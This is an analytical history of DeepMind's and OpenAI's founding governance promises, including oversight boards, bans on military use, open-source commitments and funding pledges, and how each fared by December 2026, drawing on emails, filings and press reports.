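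In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis defended the new policy by saying that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely able to. He also argued that powerful models were now widely available, so Google could no longer keep the technology out of military hands by refusing to sell it. He wanted to work on defences against cyber and biological attacks and still opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

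The argument from availability supports selling armies what they could get elsewhere, but not Google's best models, which Hassabis told Perrigo were somewhat better than the open ones. Defending against cyber and biological attacks is a stronger reason, but Google could have allowed defensive work and kept the rest of the ban. The threat to democracies is a serious argument for changing the policy, though that argument is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's claim in the same interview that "nothing's changed about our principles".

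### Military work in 2026

By early 2026 Google had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon for unclassified work. In late April it amended the contract to allow the use of Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* notes that the military uses such networks for mission planning and weapons targeting.

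The Next Web quotes a clause in the amendment under which Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or weapons that act autonomously "without appropriate human oversight and control". The clause is much weaker than the 2014 ban because it accepts autonomous weapons with appropriate oversight, does not cover surveillance abroad, and is worded more like a statement of intent than a prohibition. That may be why The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, published before Google confirmed the agreement, described it as lacking the restrictions that Anthropic had insisted on in its own dealings with the Pentagon.

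More than 600 Google employees had asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to reject all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied in a memo that Google had worked with defence departments since its earliest days. He also endorsed the view that current AI was unsuitable for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. But the memo did not explain how anyone would check compliance on a classified system, as Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* points out. The paperwork is also hard to see, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) relied on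 records that The Intercept had sued to obtain.

Google still turns down some weapons work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. But the company makes these choices case by case and can decide differently next time.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried to stop the classified deal from inside and then resigned. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* and related posts describe how he petitioned Dean with the support of more than 250 colleagues and proposed a body to review military uses. Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic but did not champion the proposal. Turner then wrote to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Google signed the deal before they had evaluated the idea. This is one angry participant's account, but it suggests that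 in 2026 a DeepMind employee who objected to a military contract had no safety board to turn to and could only appeal to executives, who were free to ignore him. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had also resigned over military contracts.

The founders' informal leverage has also shrunk. Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Hassabis had stepped back and Koray Kavukcuoglu led Google's AI work from California. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would lose its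 independence.

### What became of each term

"Dropped" fits the board slightly better than "never carried out", because DeepMind did convene it. But the founders had asked for independent overseers, and a single informal meeting of interested parties could also be called a failure to ever carry that out. The label for control of AGI is correct only if Hodson's source described the agreement accurately and nobody has cancelled it since.

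| Term | Outcome by December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent oversight board | Dropped | It has one known meeting, in August 2015 |
| Ban on military and weapons uses | Dropped | Google sells Gemini to the Pentagon for any lawful purpose |
| Ban on surveillance uses | Dropped | Google deleted its public rule in 2025, and the 2026 clause covers only domestic mass surveillance |
| Board control of any AGI that DeepMind builds | Untested | Google has not declared that it has built AGI |

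## OpenAI's founding promises, 2015 to early 2017

Sam Altman's first argument for a new lab was that Google should not be the one to build AGI. On May 25, 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, he emailed Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not" possible, so it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and recruit many of the 50 best researchers. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, while the staff could earn as much as at a successful startup. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

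Even if Altman was right on both points, a second lab would give Google a reason to hurry. Hassabis had hoped to avoid a race between labs by gathering the best scientists in one project. Musk hosted DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX that August. Neither Musk nor Altman raised the risk of a race in the 2015 emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Altman also wrote that the lab would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation", and in June he was planning a public letter on the constraints AI needed. OpenAI put no such promise in its founding documents. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter by law professors, former OpenAI employees and others, cites a 2023 TIME report that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI rules, which seems inconsistent with supporting all regulation.

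### Who would control dangerous technology

Altman's plan of June 24 would have given outsiders a majority on the board, so Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz could have outvoted him and Musk on what it meant to use the technology for the good of the world. Altman also thought the head of the research team probably shouldn't sit on the board, so that the person doing the work would not be judging it. He and Musk never discussed a more independent arrangement in the published emails, but Altman did not tell Musk whether any of the three outsiders had agreed to serve. In October Gates had not even committed to a donation, though Altman hoped to have him "locked down next week", according to The Verge.

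That month Altman proposed a Safety Board, which he called the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Once the lab's managers decided that a system was ready, the Safety Board would also have to agree. This check works only if different people make the two decisions. Altman and Musk, the lab's two leading founders, were to be the board's first members, with up to three others joining over the next year, so at the start they would have controlled both decisions.

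By November 20 Altman had replaced the separate board with the bylaw that would require the directors' consent for dangerous releases. He also promised to mention the bylaw in the researchers' employment contracts. The contracts mattered because the rule depended on a researcher recognising the danger and asking the board first.

OpenAI adopted its bylaws on January 4, 2016, and later sent a copy to California's attorney general with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The 11 pages cover audits, executive pay, grants and the notice directors must receive before a meeting. They contain no rule about consent to a release and do not establish a Safety Board. The directors had authority over all the corporation's activities, so they could stop a release they knew about, but the bylaws did not require anyone to ask them.

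The directors could still have created a safety committee by majority vote, and the bylaws would have required it to keep minutes. No public record shows that they created one in OpenAI's early years. The board announced a Safety and Security Committee only in May 2024, and that September the committee gained authority to delay model releases. The employment contracts are harder to check. When Greg Brockman told Musk on November 22 what the standard job offer included, he listed an agreement on confidentiality and inventions but did not mention a safety clause. A confidentiality agreement would have stopped researchers from releasing work on their own, but it would not have required the board to review anything.

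The bylaws also let the directors choose one another. Each director automatically became a "member" of the corporation, and only members could elect directors, remove them or amend the bylaws. But OpenAI's certificate of incorporation stated that the corporation had no members. The contradiction suggests the drafters were in a hurry, but it made little practical difference because members and directors were the same people.

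In August 2017 the registration form listed three directors: Altman, Musk and Christopher Clark, OpenAI's president. Any two of them could have removed the third without giving a reason. Musk had told Altman in October 2015 that he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction", but he had one vote and no veto.

### Musk's doubts about a nonprofit

Musk did not immediately like the idea of a nonprofit. He replied on November 20 that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders. Musk did not explain how the two would divide the work, but the nonprofit presumably would not have controlled the company.

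OpenAI (2024) published this exchange while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, under a heading that it had started as a nonprofit "which Elon questioned". Musk did question it, but The Verge describes another email from November 2015 in which he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity. The charity would still try to earn more than it spent and would keep the surplus as cash reserves. Musk opened that email by praising a "great call with Greg", and Brockman's email of November 22 followed a phone call with Musk. If it was the same call, Musk had accepted a charity soon after questioning it, and OpenAI published only his initial doubts.

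Musk's objection was partly about pay. Brockman was offering researchers a salary of $175,000 and a 0.25% share of each batch of startups that joined Y Combinator while they were at the lab. Altman hoped to remove a conflict of interest by letting the researchers get rich without profiting from what they built. Musk thought that combining stock with a salary from a charity "muddies the alignment of incentives".

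The Y Combinator stock stayed in the package, and Musk added SpaceX shares as an alternative. In February 2016 Brockman estimated that a $125,000 bonus taken in Y Combinator stock might be worth about $750,000 when staff could sell it eight years later. Employees of the charity could therefore own part of a business run by either of its two co-chairs, which gave them a financial interest in Altman's or Musk's other work, though no reason to sell AI.

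The lab relied partly on personal promises to keep its founding team together. On December 11, hours before the public launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman answered that Sutskever had just given his word. The next day the lab raised its founding employees' salaries by $100,000 each. Brockman later wrote that, in return, it asked them to make "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers" and to trust that the lab would take care of them.

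### What OpenAI filed and announced

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015, the same day Altman and Musk were exchanging drafts of the launch announcement. The original certificate is worded differently from the purpose clause about AGI that The Verge attributes to it in its account of the trial exhibits.

| Subject | Certificate filed in December 2015 | Wording quoted by The Verge |
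|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To fund research, development and distribution of AI technology | To ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |
| Sharing | OpenAI would "seek to open source technology" for the public benefit where applicable | OpenAI would seek to "distribute" the technology on the same terms |
| Safety | No mention | The corporation may support efforts to develop and distribute AGI safely |
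| Private gain | Not organised for anyone's private gain | The same |

The AGI wording almost certainly comes from a later amendment. Not for Private Gain traces it to amended articles that OpenAI filed on April 23, 2020. California asked for the certificate and all its amendments on its registration form, and OpenAI sent only the original in August 2017, so the change probably came between then and April 2020. A federal judge also quoted the original wording in a January 2026 order, which FindLaw reproduces as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

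In 2015, OpenAI's legal purpose mentioned open source but was not specific to AGI. Anyone who mistakes the later text for the original will think that OpenAI's founding promise was specific to AGI and did not mention open source.

Altman had told Musk in June that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and the judge treated this as a point the founders had agreed on. But the purposes stated in the certificate do not include the word "safety". The certificate's strictest terms concerned money. OpenAI "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its charitable purposes, barred its directors and officers from taking a share of its income or assets, and promised to give any remaining assets to another charity or a government if it closed. The directors could amend the certificate, but charity law limited what they could do with assets people had already donated.

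The December 11 announcement was broader. It described OpenAI's goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It set no limits on what the lab could release and did not specify who would decide what benefited humanity. Of the safeguards Altman had suggested since June, only nonprofit ownership of the technology appeared in both the filing and the announcement.

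### How open OpenAI meant to be

The founders had several reasons for openness. Brockman wanted the lab to enter the field as a "neutral group" that collaborated widely, which he thought would attract researchers. Musk suggested calling the lab "Freemind" to convey that its digital intelligence would be freely available to all. He contrasted this with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

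Brockman also made an argument about safety. In March 2016, he drafted a reply to a Wired fact-checker saying that if many AI agents had about the same abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. His argument depends on how suddenly AI improves. If progress is gradual, rivals with access to the same research may stay close enough to restrain one another. In a "hard takeoff", a system quickly goes from ordinary abilities to overwhelming ones, and the first developer to build one may have no rival strong enough to resist.

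Someone had raised that objection with Musk on January 2, 2016. They warned that open sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, and linked to an essay called *Should AI Be Open?* The sender's name is blacked out in the published copy, but it may have been Hassabis, who knew Musk and ran the rival lab. If so, he had a competitive interest in whether AI was open sourced, as well as a serious argument.

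Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He agreed that if a hard takeoff was possible and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. As the lab got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term.

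Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. OpenAI (2024) cites this as proof that he understood the mission did not require the lab to open-source AGI. The reply is good evidence that he accepted some future secrecy, since Sutskever had been explicit about it, but weaker evidence that he accepted secrecy for commercial reasons, because Sutskever was answering a question about danger.

The public heard less about these reservations. Brockman's draft for Wired did say that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved that answer too. But OpenAI made a much simpler promise in its application for tax exemption, filed with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that September. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, it promised to make its research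 freely available and share its software under open source licences. It also said it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial ..." and had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies.

These were statements of intent to a tax authority. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that the application looked typical and that a charity may change its plans if it reports the change on its tax returns. OpenAI reported such a change. Simon Willison, a software developer who compared the returns, found that in 2018 the charity deleted a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

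OpenAI's April 2018 Charter kept a commitment to publish research, subject to safety and security concerns, according to the policy database AGORA. In 2019 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive one-year licence to sell one of its models, and OpenAI could not make that model open source during that year. The licence went beyond Sutskever's reasoning in January 2016 because it restricted sharing to protect a customer's business.

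OpenAI now interprets openness as wide access to its products, including a free version of ChatGPT. In a statement on what it calls "democratic AI", it has also written that it wants to ["open source very capable models"]. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the founding commitment as letting others freely use the models, code and research. That fairly summarizes how the promise sounded in 2015, but the certificate required OpenAI only to "seek to" open-source technology "when applicable", without defining when that was.

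### The $1 billion pledge

Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise $100 million. On November 22, 2015, Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and suggested announcing a $1 billion funding commitment. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

The launch announcement used the larger figure, $1 billion. The donors it listed included Altman, Brockman and Musk, along with Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, who both had ties to DeepMind. It also listed Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, Y Combinator's research charity, Amazon Web Services and Infosys. OpenAI said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years, and it gave no schedule for the donors' payments.

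OpenAI soon asked for much less. In February 2016 Altman asked whether Musk could give $20 million a year for three years, according to an email indexed by The Tech Emails Files. Musk's regular donations of $5 million a quarter matched that rate, but he stopped them in August 2017 while the founders were arguing over control.

Accounts differ on how much Musk gave in total. According to the court order, he gave about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office rent between 2016 and 2020. The other $25 million or so came in five quarterly payments. OpenAI's figure of "less than $45M" is consistent with this but less precise. Musk claimed in his complaint, as reported by The Hans India, that he gave more than $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017. Adding the just under $10 million in rent that he paid after leaving the board in 2018 gives about $45 million. The gap of about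 $7 million between this and the court's figure may exist because each side counted different things as gifts.

Musk also gave a figure of about $100 million in a March 2023 Twitter post, but none of these records supports it. The court's $38 million is the best estimate, because the judge listed it among the undisputed facts and it fits OpenAI's accounts. Not for Private Gain puts total donations to OpenAI at $130.5 million. Subtracting Musk's $38 million leaves $92.5 million, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that other donors gave "more than $90M".

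OpenAI received about 13% of the sum it had announced. Musk would have had to give roughly $907 million to keep his offer to Brockman, and he gave about 4% of that. Nobody appears to have turned the offer into a contract, so OpenAI probably could not have collected the rest.

OpenAI also had a $10 million loan from Altman. In September 2016 he sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing for $10 million, a discount larger than all of Musk's gifts combined. Microsoft wanted OpenAI's advice on what to offer its cloud customers, and OpenAI named it as a sponsor. This gave Microsoft an early relationship with the lab, though it was not the kind of joint venture OpenAI had ruled out in its tax application that month.

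Musk's money reached OpenAI indirectly. He first gave it to YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator that accepted donations for OpenAI until the IRS recognised the lab as a charity in November 2016. He then used donor-advised funds, which are accounts at other charities where donors can recommend gifts but no longer own the money. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling described Musk's claim that he gave on two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. She found the evidence unclear. OpenAI's tax application did not disclose any agreement with him. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late.

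### Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat

In March 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which was not part of the original pledge, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, payable over three years. The grant was nearly a quarter of all the donations OpenAI ever reported receiving. Open Philanthropy's main backers were Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, whom Altman had wanted on his five-person board.

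The grant gave Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy said on its grant page that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. Unlike Musk, it had asked for a specific role in return for its donation.

On the same page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky lived in a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he later married. He and Dario Amodei had known each other since at least 2011, when they questioned Jaan Tallinn together about the dangers of AGI.

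These ties created two conflicts of interest. Karnofsky's organisation was funding the employer of his housemates, one of whom was his future brother-in-law, and as a director he would oversee safety at the lab where they both worked. But Amodei and Christiano could also tell him things about the lab that an ordinary outside director would struggle to learn. Open Philanthropy handled the conflicts better than most others in this history by disclosing them at the time, although disclosure did not make Karnofsky independent.

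The seat was also much weaker than the "second key" of October 2015. Karnofsky had one vote and could not block a release alone. Under the bylaws, a majority of the other directors could remove him at any time, unless the grant agreement protected him. OpenAI did not list him on a form it sent to California in August 2017, five months after the grant, although the form asked for all directors. OpenAI may have used an old list, or he may have formally joined later. He served on the board until 2021.

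### What became of each promise

The $1 billion pledge is the hardest promise to label, because the donors never set a date for paying it. "Untested" does not fit, because the time to pay had come by 2017, when OpenAI's leaders decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing and could not raise enough in donations. The Safety Board is also hard to label. OpenAI apparently did not create one in its early years, but the 2024 committee received a similar power over releases, so "changed" fits better than "never carried out".

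| Promise | Outcome by December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Board of five with an outside majority | Never carried out | Altman had moved to a different plan by October 2015 |
| Safety Board as a "second key" | Changed | In 2024, almost nine years after the proposal, a committee of OpenAI's board gained authority to delay releases |
| Bylaw requiring the board's consent to dangerous releases | Never carried out | The bylaws adopted in January 2016 omit it |
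| Two outside directors | Kept | Karnofsky's seat came in 2017, and outsiders held three of six seats by November 2023 |
| Open research and software | Changed | OpenAI still shares some work but keeps its leading models closed |
| No commercial products | Dropped | OpenAI sells access to its models |
| $1 billion in funding | Never carried out | Donors gave $130.5 million |
| Musk's offer to cover any shortfall | Never carried out | He gave about $38 million |
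| Board seat for Open Philanthropy | Kept | Karnofsky served until 2021 |

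## DeepMind's failed bid for independent oversight, 2015 to 2021

DeepMind's founders kept asking for outside oversight after their safety board's only known meeting, at SpaceX in August 2015. Over the next few years they tried to persuade Google to share control of DeepMind, and when that stalled they planned to leave. The effort was code-named Project Mario. The fullest account is an essay by Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, *How Demis Hassabis Went From Idealist to Realist* (March 2026). Neither company has published the draft agreements, so most of what outsiders know about the terms probably comes from DeepMind's side, which wanted them.

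### A board of nine

In August 2015 Google announced that it would reorganise under a new parent company, Alphabet, with separate companies for ventures further from its main business. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to be one of them. As part of the reorganisation, Google offered the founders a "3-3-3 board", with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. In 2016 the two sides put the plan into a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points written before the full contract.

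This board could have been much more useful than the safety board, which would have little to do until DeepMind built AGI. A company's directors normally approve its budget, chief executive and largest contracts, so they have decisions to make every month.

A majority on a board of nine is five. If the three DeepMind members voted together against the three from Alphabet, they needed two of the three independents. Suppose that each independent sided with DeepMind with probability p, regardless of what the others did. DeepMind would then win with probability

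3p² − 2p³.

That comes to 78% at p = 0.7 and 22% at p = 0.3. Whoever chose the independent members would therefore have had a large say in every dispute. The founders would also have had to stay united, because if one of them had sided with Alphabet, Alphabet would have needed only one independent member's vote to win.

Ownership was also a problem, as it had been with the sale agreement. Alphabet would still have owned all the shares, so unless a contract gave someone else the right to stop it, it could have removed the independent members after losing a vote.

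Some Alphabet executives, including Ruth Porat, then the chief financial officer, opposed making DeepMind a separate company. They argued that AI was too important to Alphabet's strategy and that DeepMind, unlike the driverless car business, had only one customer, Google.

In November 2016 Sundar Pichai, who ran Google, and David Drummond, Alphabet's chief legal officer, went back on the term sheet. DeepMind had become much more valuable since the talks began. Its program AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at Go in March, and Pichai had told shareholders in April that computing was moving to an "AI first" world. Sharing control of DeepMind now meant giving up more, which may be why Google changed its mind, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

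The 3-3-3 board was never set up, and the founders could do little about the reversal in court. A term sheet usually doesn't oblige the parties to complete the deal. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), Britain's highest court held that even an agreement to negotiate in good faith was unenforceable, because each side must be free to pursue its own interests. Delaware's courts, by contrast, have awarded damages when a party broke an express promise to negotiate in good faith. But DeepMind would have had to sue its own parent, which could replace the directors who brought the case.

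### The plan to leave

The founders then planned to take their team out of Google with $5 billion of outside money. Reid Hoffman privately promised $1 billion of it in January 2017, when he and Hassabis were at Asilomar, California, for a meeting on beneficial AI. The Future of Life Institute, a charity co-founded by Jaan Tallinn, hosted the meeting, which produced a set of public principles. One was that superintelligence should be developed for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organisation. Hoffman's money would have helped fund a structure meant to serve that purpose.

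Hoffman, one of OpenAI's original donors, had promised more than seven times all the donations OpenAI ever reported receiving. He could probably have afforded it, because Microsoft had bought LinkedIn a month earlier and his shares were worth nearly $3 billion. But he would have been committing about a third of that sum to one project, and he made the offer in conversation. Musk had made a similar offer to OpenAI in 2015 and paid about 4% of it. Hoffman's promise was never tested, because DeepMind did not leave.

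At its 2017 rate of spending, DeepMind could have run for almost 11 years on $5 billion. Its British accounts for that year show revenue of £54 million and a loss of £302 million, so it was spending about $460 million a year. But in the five years to 2024 its operating expenses averaged about $1.9 billion a year, and at that rate the money would have lasted less than three years. All of DeepMind's revenue in those five years, about $7.8 billion, came from other parts of Alphabet. An independent DeepMind would have had to find customers quickly or go back to investors, which was the problem that had led Hassabis to sell.

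Google also controlled most of what the founders would have needed to take with them, including the company that employed DeepMind's staff. Any researcher could resign, but the founders could not move everyone's contract to a new company without Google's agreement, and the new company would have had to match Google's salaries and shares. The founders also had to be careful about approaching staff, because under English law a director who recruits colleagues for a competitor while still in office risks breaching the duty of loyalty.

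Google owned the intellectual property too. British employers normally own the inventions and code that their staff produce at work. The team would have left with its knowledge and reputation, but without its software or the special chips that AlphaGo ran on.

This is hard to reconcile with the sale terms that Hodson reported, which, in 9to5Google's summary, stopped Google from "unilaterally taking control" of the technology. Both accounts could be true if the agreement restricted Google's use of the technology but gave the founders no right to take it away, or if the agreement mattered only once DeepMind had built AGI. In either case, it would have been less useful in an ordinary dispute than Hodson's source believed.

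The threat to leave still gave the founders some leverage. A mass resignation would have hurt Google even if the new company failed, and Google could not make researchers stay and work hard. Talks resumed after the founders made their plan, and in 2018 led to a more generous term sheet than the one Google had abandoned. But the threat worked only if Google believed the founders would accept years of legal trouble and start again without their code.

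### The global interest company

In June 2017, DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that DeepMind would become a "global interest company". The term was DeepMind's own and has no meaning in British law. The legal form would be a company limited by guarantee, which many British charities use.

A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company closes with debts. Because the company has no shares, nobody can buy control of it on a stock market. Its articles, the rules that govern it, usually forbid it to pay profits to members, but the law does not require that of every such company.

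The members can still remove directors by a simple majority and change most of the articles with 75% of the votes. If Alphabet had been the only member, it could have controlled the new company almost as firmly as the old one. The founders needed members independent of Alphabet, and probably articles that made the company's purpose harder to change. The Companies Act permits such protection, called entrenchment, but the members can always remove it if they all agree.

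British law also has no procedure for turning a company with shares directly into one limited by guarantee. DeepMind's founders would have had to set up a new company and move the staff, contracts and intellectual property into it. Google would have had to agree to each transfer, so the founders had promised their employees a structure they could not deliver on their own.

Early in 2018 they came close to an agreement. A new term sheet provided for $15 billion over ten years. At $1.5 billion a year, that was about three times what DeepMind had spent in 2017, and it would have spared the founders from raising money from outside investors. It would also have left the lab dependent on Google. A funder that pays annually can put pressure on a board without holding any votes, unless the contract obliges it to pay regardless of what the board decides.

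The deal collapsed in April 2018, but the public did not learn that the talks had ended until Parmy Olson reported it in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021. According to techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, DeepMind had told its staff only "late last month". If so, some employees who heard the announcement in Scotland waited nearly four years to learn that it would not happen. The founders may have kept asking for something smaller after 2018, which would explain the gap between the deal's collapse and the end of the talks. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind*, lists a partial spin-out among the options they put forward.

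The founders had argued that a single corporation shouldn't control such powerful AI, but Google objected on financial grounds. The post *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging* quotes a report that Google thought nonprofit status made no sense after it had spent so much on DeepMind. In 2019 Google had waived about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. This spending justified a claim to some return, but a contract could have provided one, for example by letting Google use DeepMind's research in its products while an independent board decided what was safe to release. Google's objection therefore better explains its refusal to give DeepMind away than its refusal to share control.

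DeepMind never became a global interest company, and Google kept oversight in-house. Singh reports that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Its members would be judging projects that their own employer wanted to sell, though they could catch mistakes and would know far more about the technology than most outsiders.

### What personal relationships could do

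Personal relationships influenced the talks several times. Larry Page, who had led the purchase of DeepMind, supported the founders' wish for independence. A dinner between Pichai and Suleyman also affected the negotiations. Hoffman's friendship gave the founders an alternative to Google that no bank would have offered. Hassabis and Suleyman were old friends, which helped them negotiate as one side.

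Page's support is the most puzzling, because he had the power to act on it, yet it never led to a signed contract. He was Alphabet's chief executive, and he and Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, held just over half of the shareholders' votes. But he would have been giving up control of an important asset that belonged to all the shareholders, to whom Alphabet's directors owed a fiduciary duty. He also let Pichai run Google day to day, and overruling him would have damaged that arrangement.

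The people who had brought goodwill to the talks also left their roles. Suleyman went on leave from DeepMind in August 2019 and moved to a job at Google that December. Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive the same month, and Pichai, who already ran Google, replaced him. Drummond left in January 2020. By the time DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over, Hassabis was negotiating without his old friend Suleyman or his main supporter, Page, and Alphabet's chief executive was someone who had helped to reverse the first deal.

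### Two smaller experiments

Suleyman's health team tried a more modest kind of oversight. DeepMind Health built Streams, an app that warned hospital doctors about patients with acute kidney injury. In April 2016 Hodson revealed in New Scientist that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind data on about 1.6 million patients for the project. Most of them did not have the condition. Britain's data protection regulator ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the law.

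DeepMind appointed an Independent Review Panel in 2016 to examine its health team's work. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel, and its members included Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet. They worked unpaid, had a budget to commission their own audits, and published their findings. They did not have to defend DeepMind and criticised the original agreement with the hospital, but they could not block anything.

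In its 2018 report, the panel asked how DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet later told it to break a promise. Months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and it closed the panel because a British body no longer suited a global business. DeepMind had previously assured patients that it would never connect their data to Google's accounts or products. The transfer didn't necessarily break that assurance, since the hospitals still controlled the data and had to agree to new contracts. But the panel's job was to check on such assurances, and DeepMind closed it just when patients had the most reason to want it.

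Google's own attempt ended much faster. On March 26, 2019, it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to advise it on applying its AI Principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

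Some critics objected to James, while others thought a council with no power and four meetings a year was only for show. Google could have met the second objection by giving the council access to real decisions, but that would have strengthened the first, because people care more about who sits on a body with power. The 3-3-3 board would have faced the same problem. Alphabet and DeepMind would have had to find three people they both trusted, then explain to everyone else why those three should help decide the future of AGI.

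### Hassabis's case for trust

According to Mallaby, Hassabis has concluded from these years that personal trust and a say in decisions do more for safety than governance structures. In this view, nobody can write rules in advance for a technology that does not yet exist, and a board of eminent outsiders may understand it poorly or lose its nerve in a crisis, while a respected scientist inside the company hears about problems early and can argue with the company before it decides.

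Some of the later history supports him. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of both. An independent DeepMind would have had no authority over Google Brain, which might have become another competitor. By staying, Hassabis gained influence over all of Google's most advanced models. Formal power also proved fragile at OpenAI, where the nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023 but he returned as chief executive within days.

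But Hassabis's experience is weak evidence against governance structures, because he never got one. The safety board met once, and Google abandoned both term sheets before anyone could find out how a divided board would behave. The founders failed to persuade Google to give up control after it had already bought the company. They might have done better by insisting on a board with real powers in 2013, when another buyer may still have been bidding.

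Having a say in decisions is also only as useful as what the person does with it. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement that ended Google's public pledge on weapons and surveillance. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that he and his co-author cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". He may have prevented something worse, but outsiders cannot know what he argued for in private, which is a serious drawback of relying on trust. An executive who loses an argument usually has to defend the result, whereas a board that rejects a contract leaves a record in its minutes and vote.

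Alex Turner's failed attempt to stop the Pentagon deal in 2026 shows how this affected staff. The 25-page proposal that Hassabis passed to the policy staff included contract language and methods of oversight, and Turner says that experts on military and surveillance law praised it. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign a deal without restrictions, so employees who trusted them had little reason to organise. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Andreas Kirsch, the DeepMind researcher who had described the safety board's only meeting, called the final contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called what happened "a cautionary tale" in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, noting that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that something like this would not happen.

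Some staff in London have since sought protection that does not depend on any executive, and in May 2026 they began a campaign for union recognition. Nolan reports that Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. British law can force an employer to bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and holidays, but it does not give the union a say over military contracts, so the employees would have to win that through negotiation.

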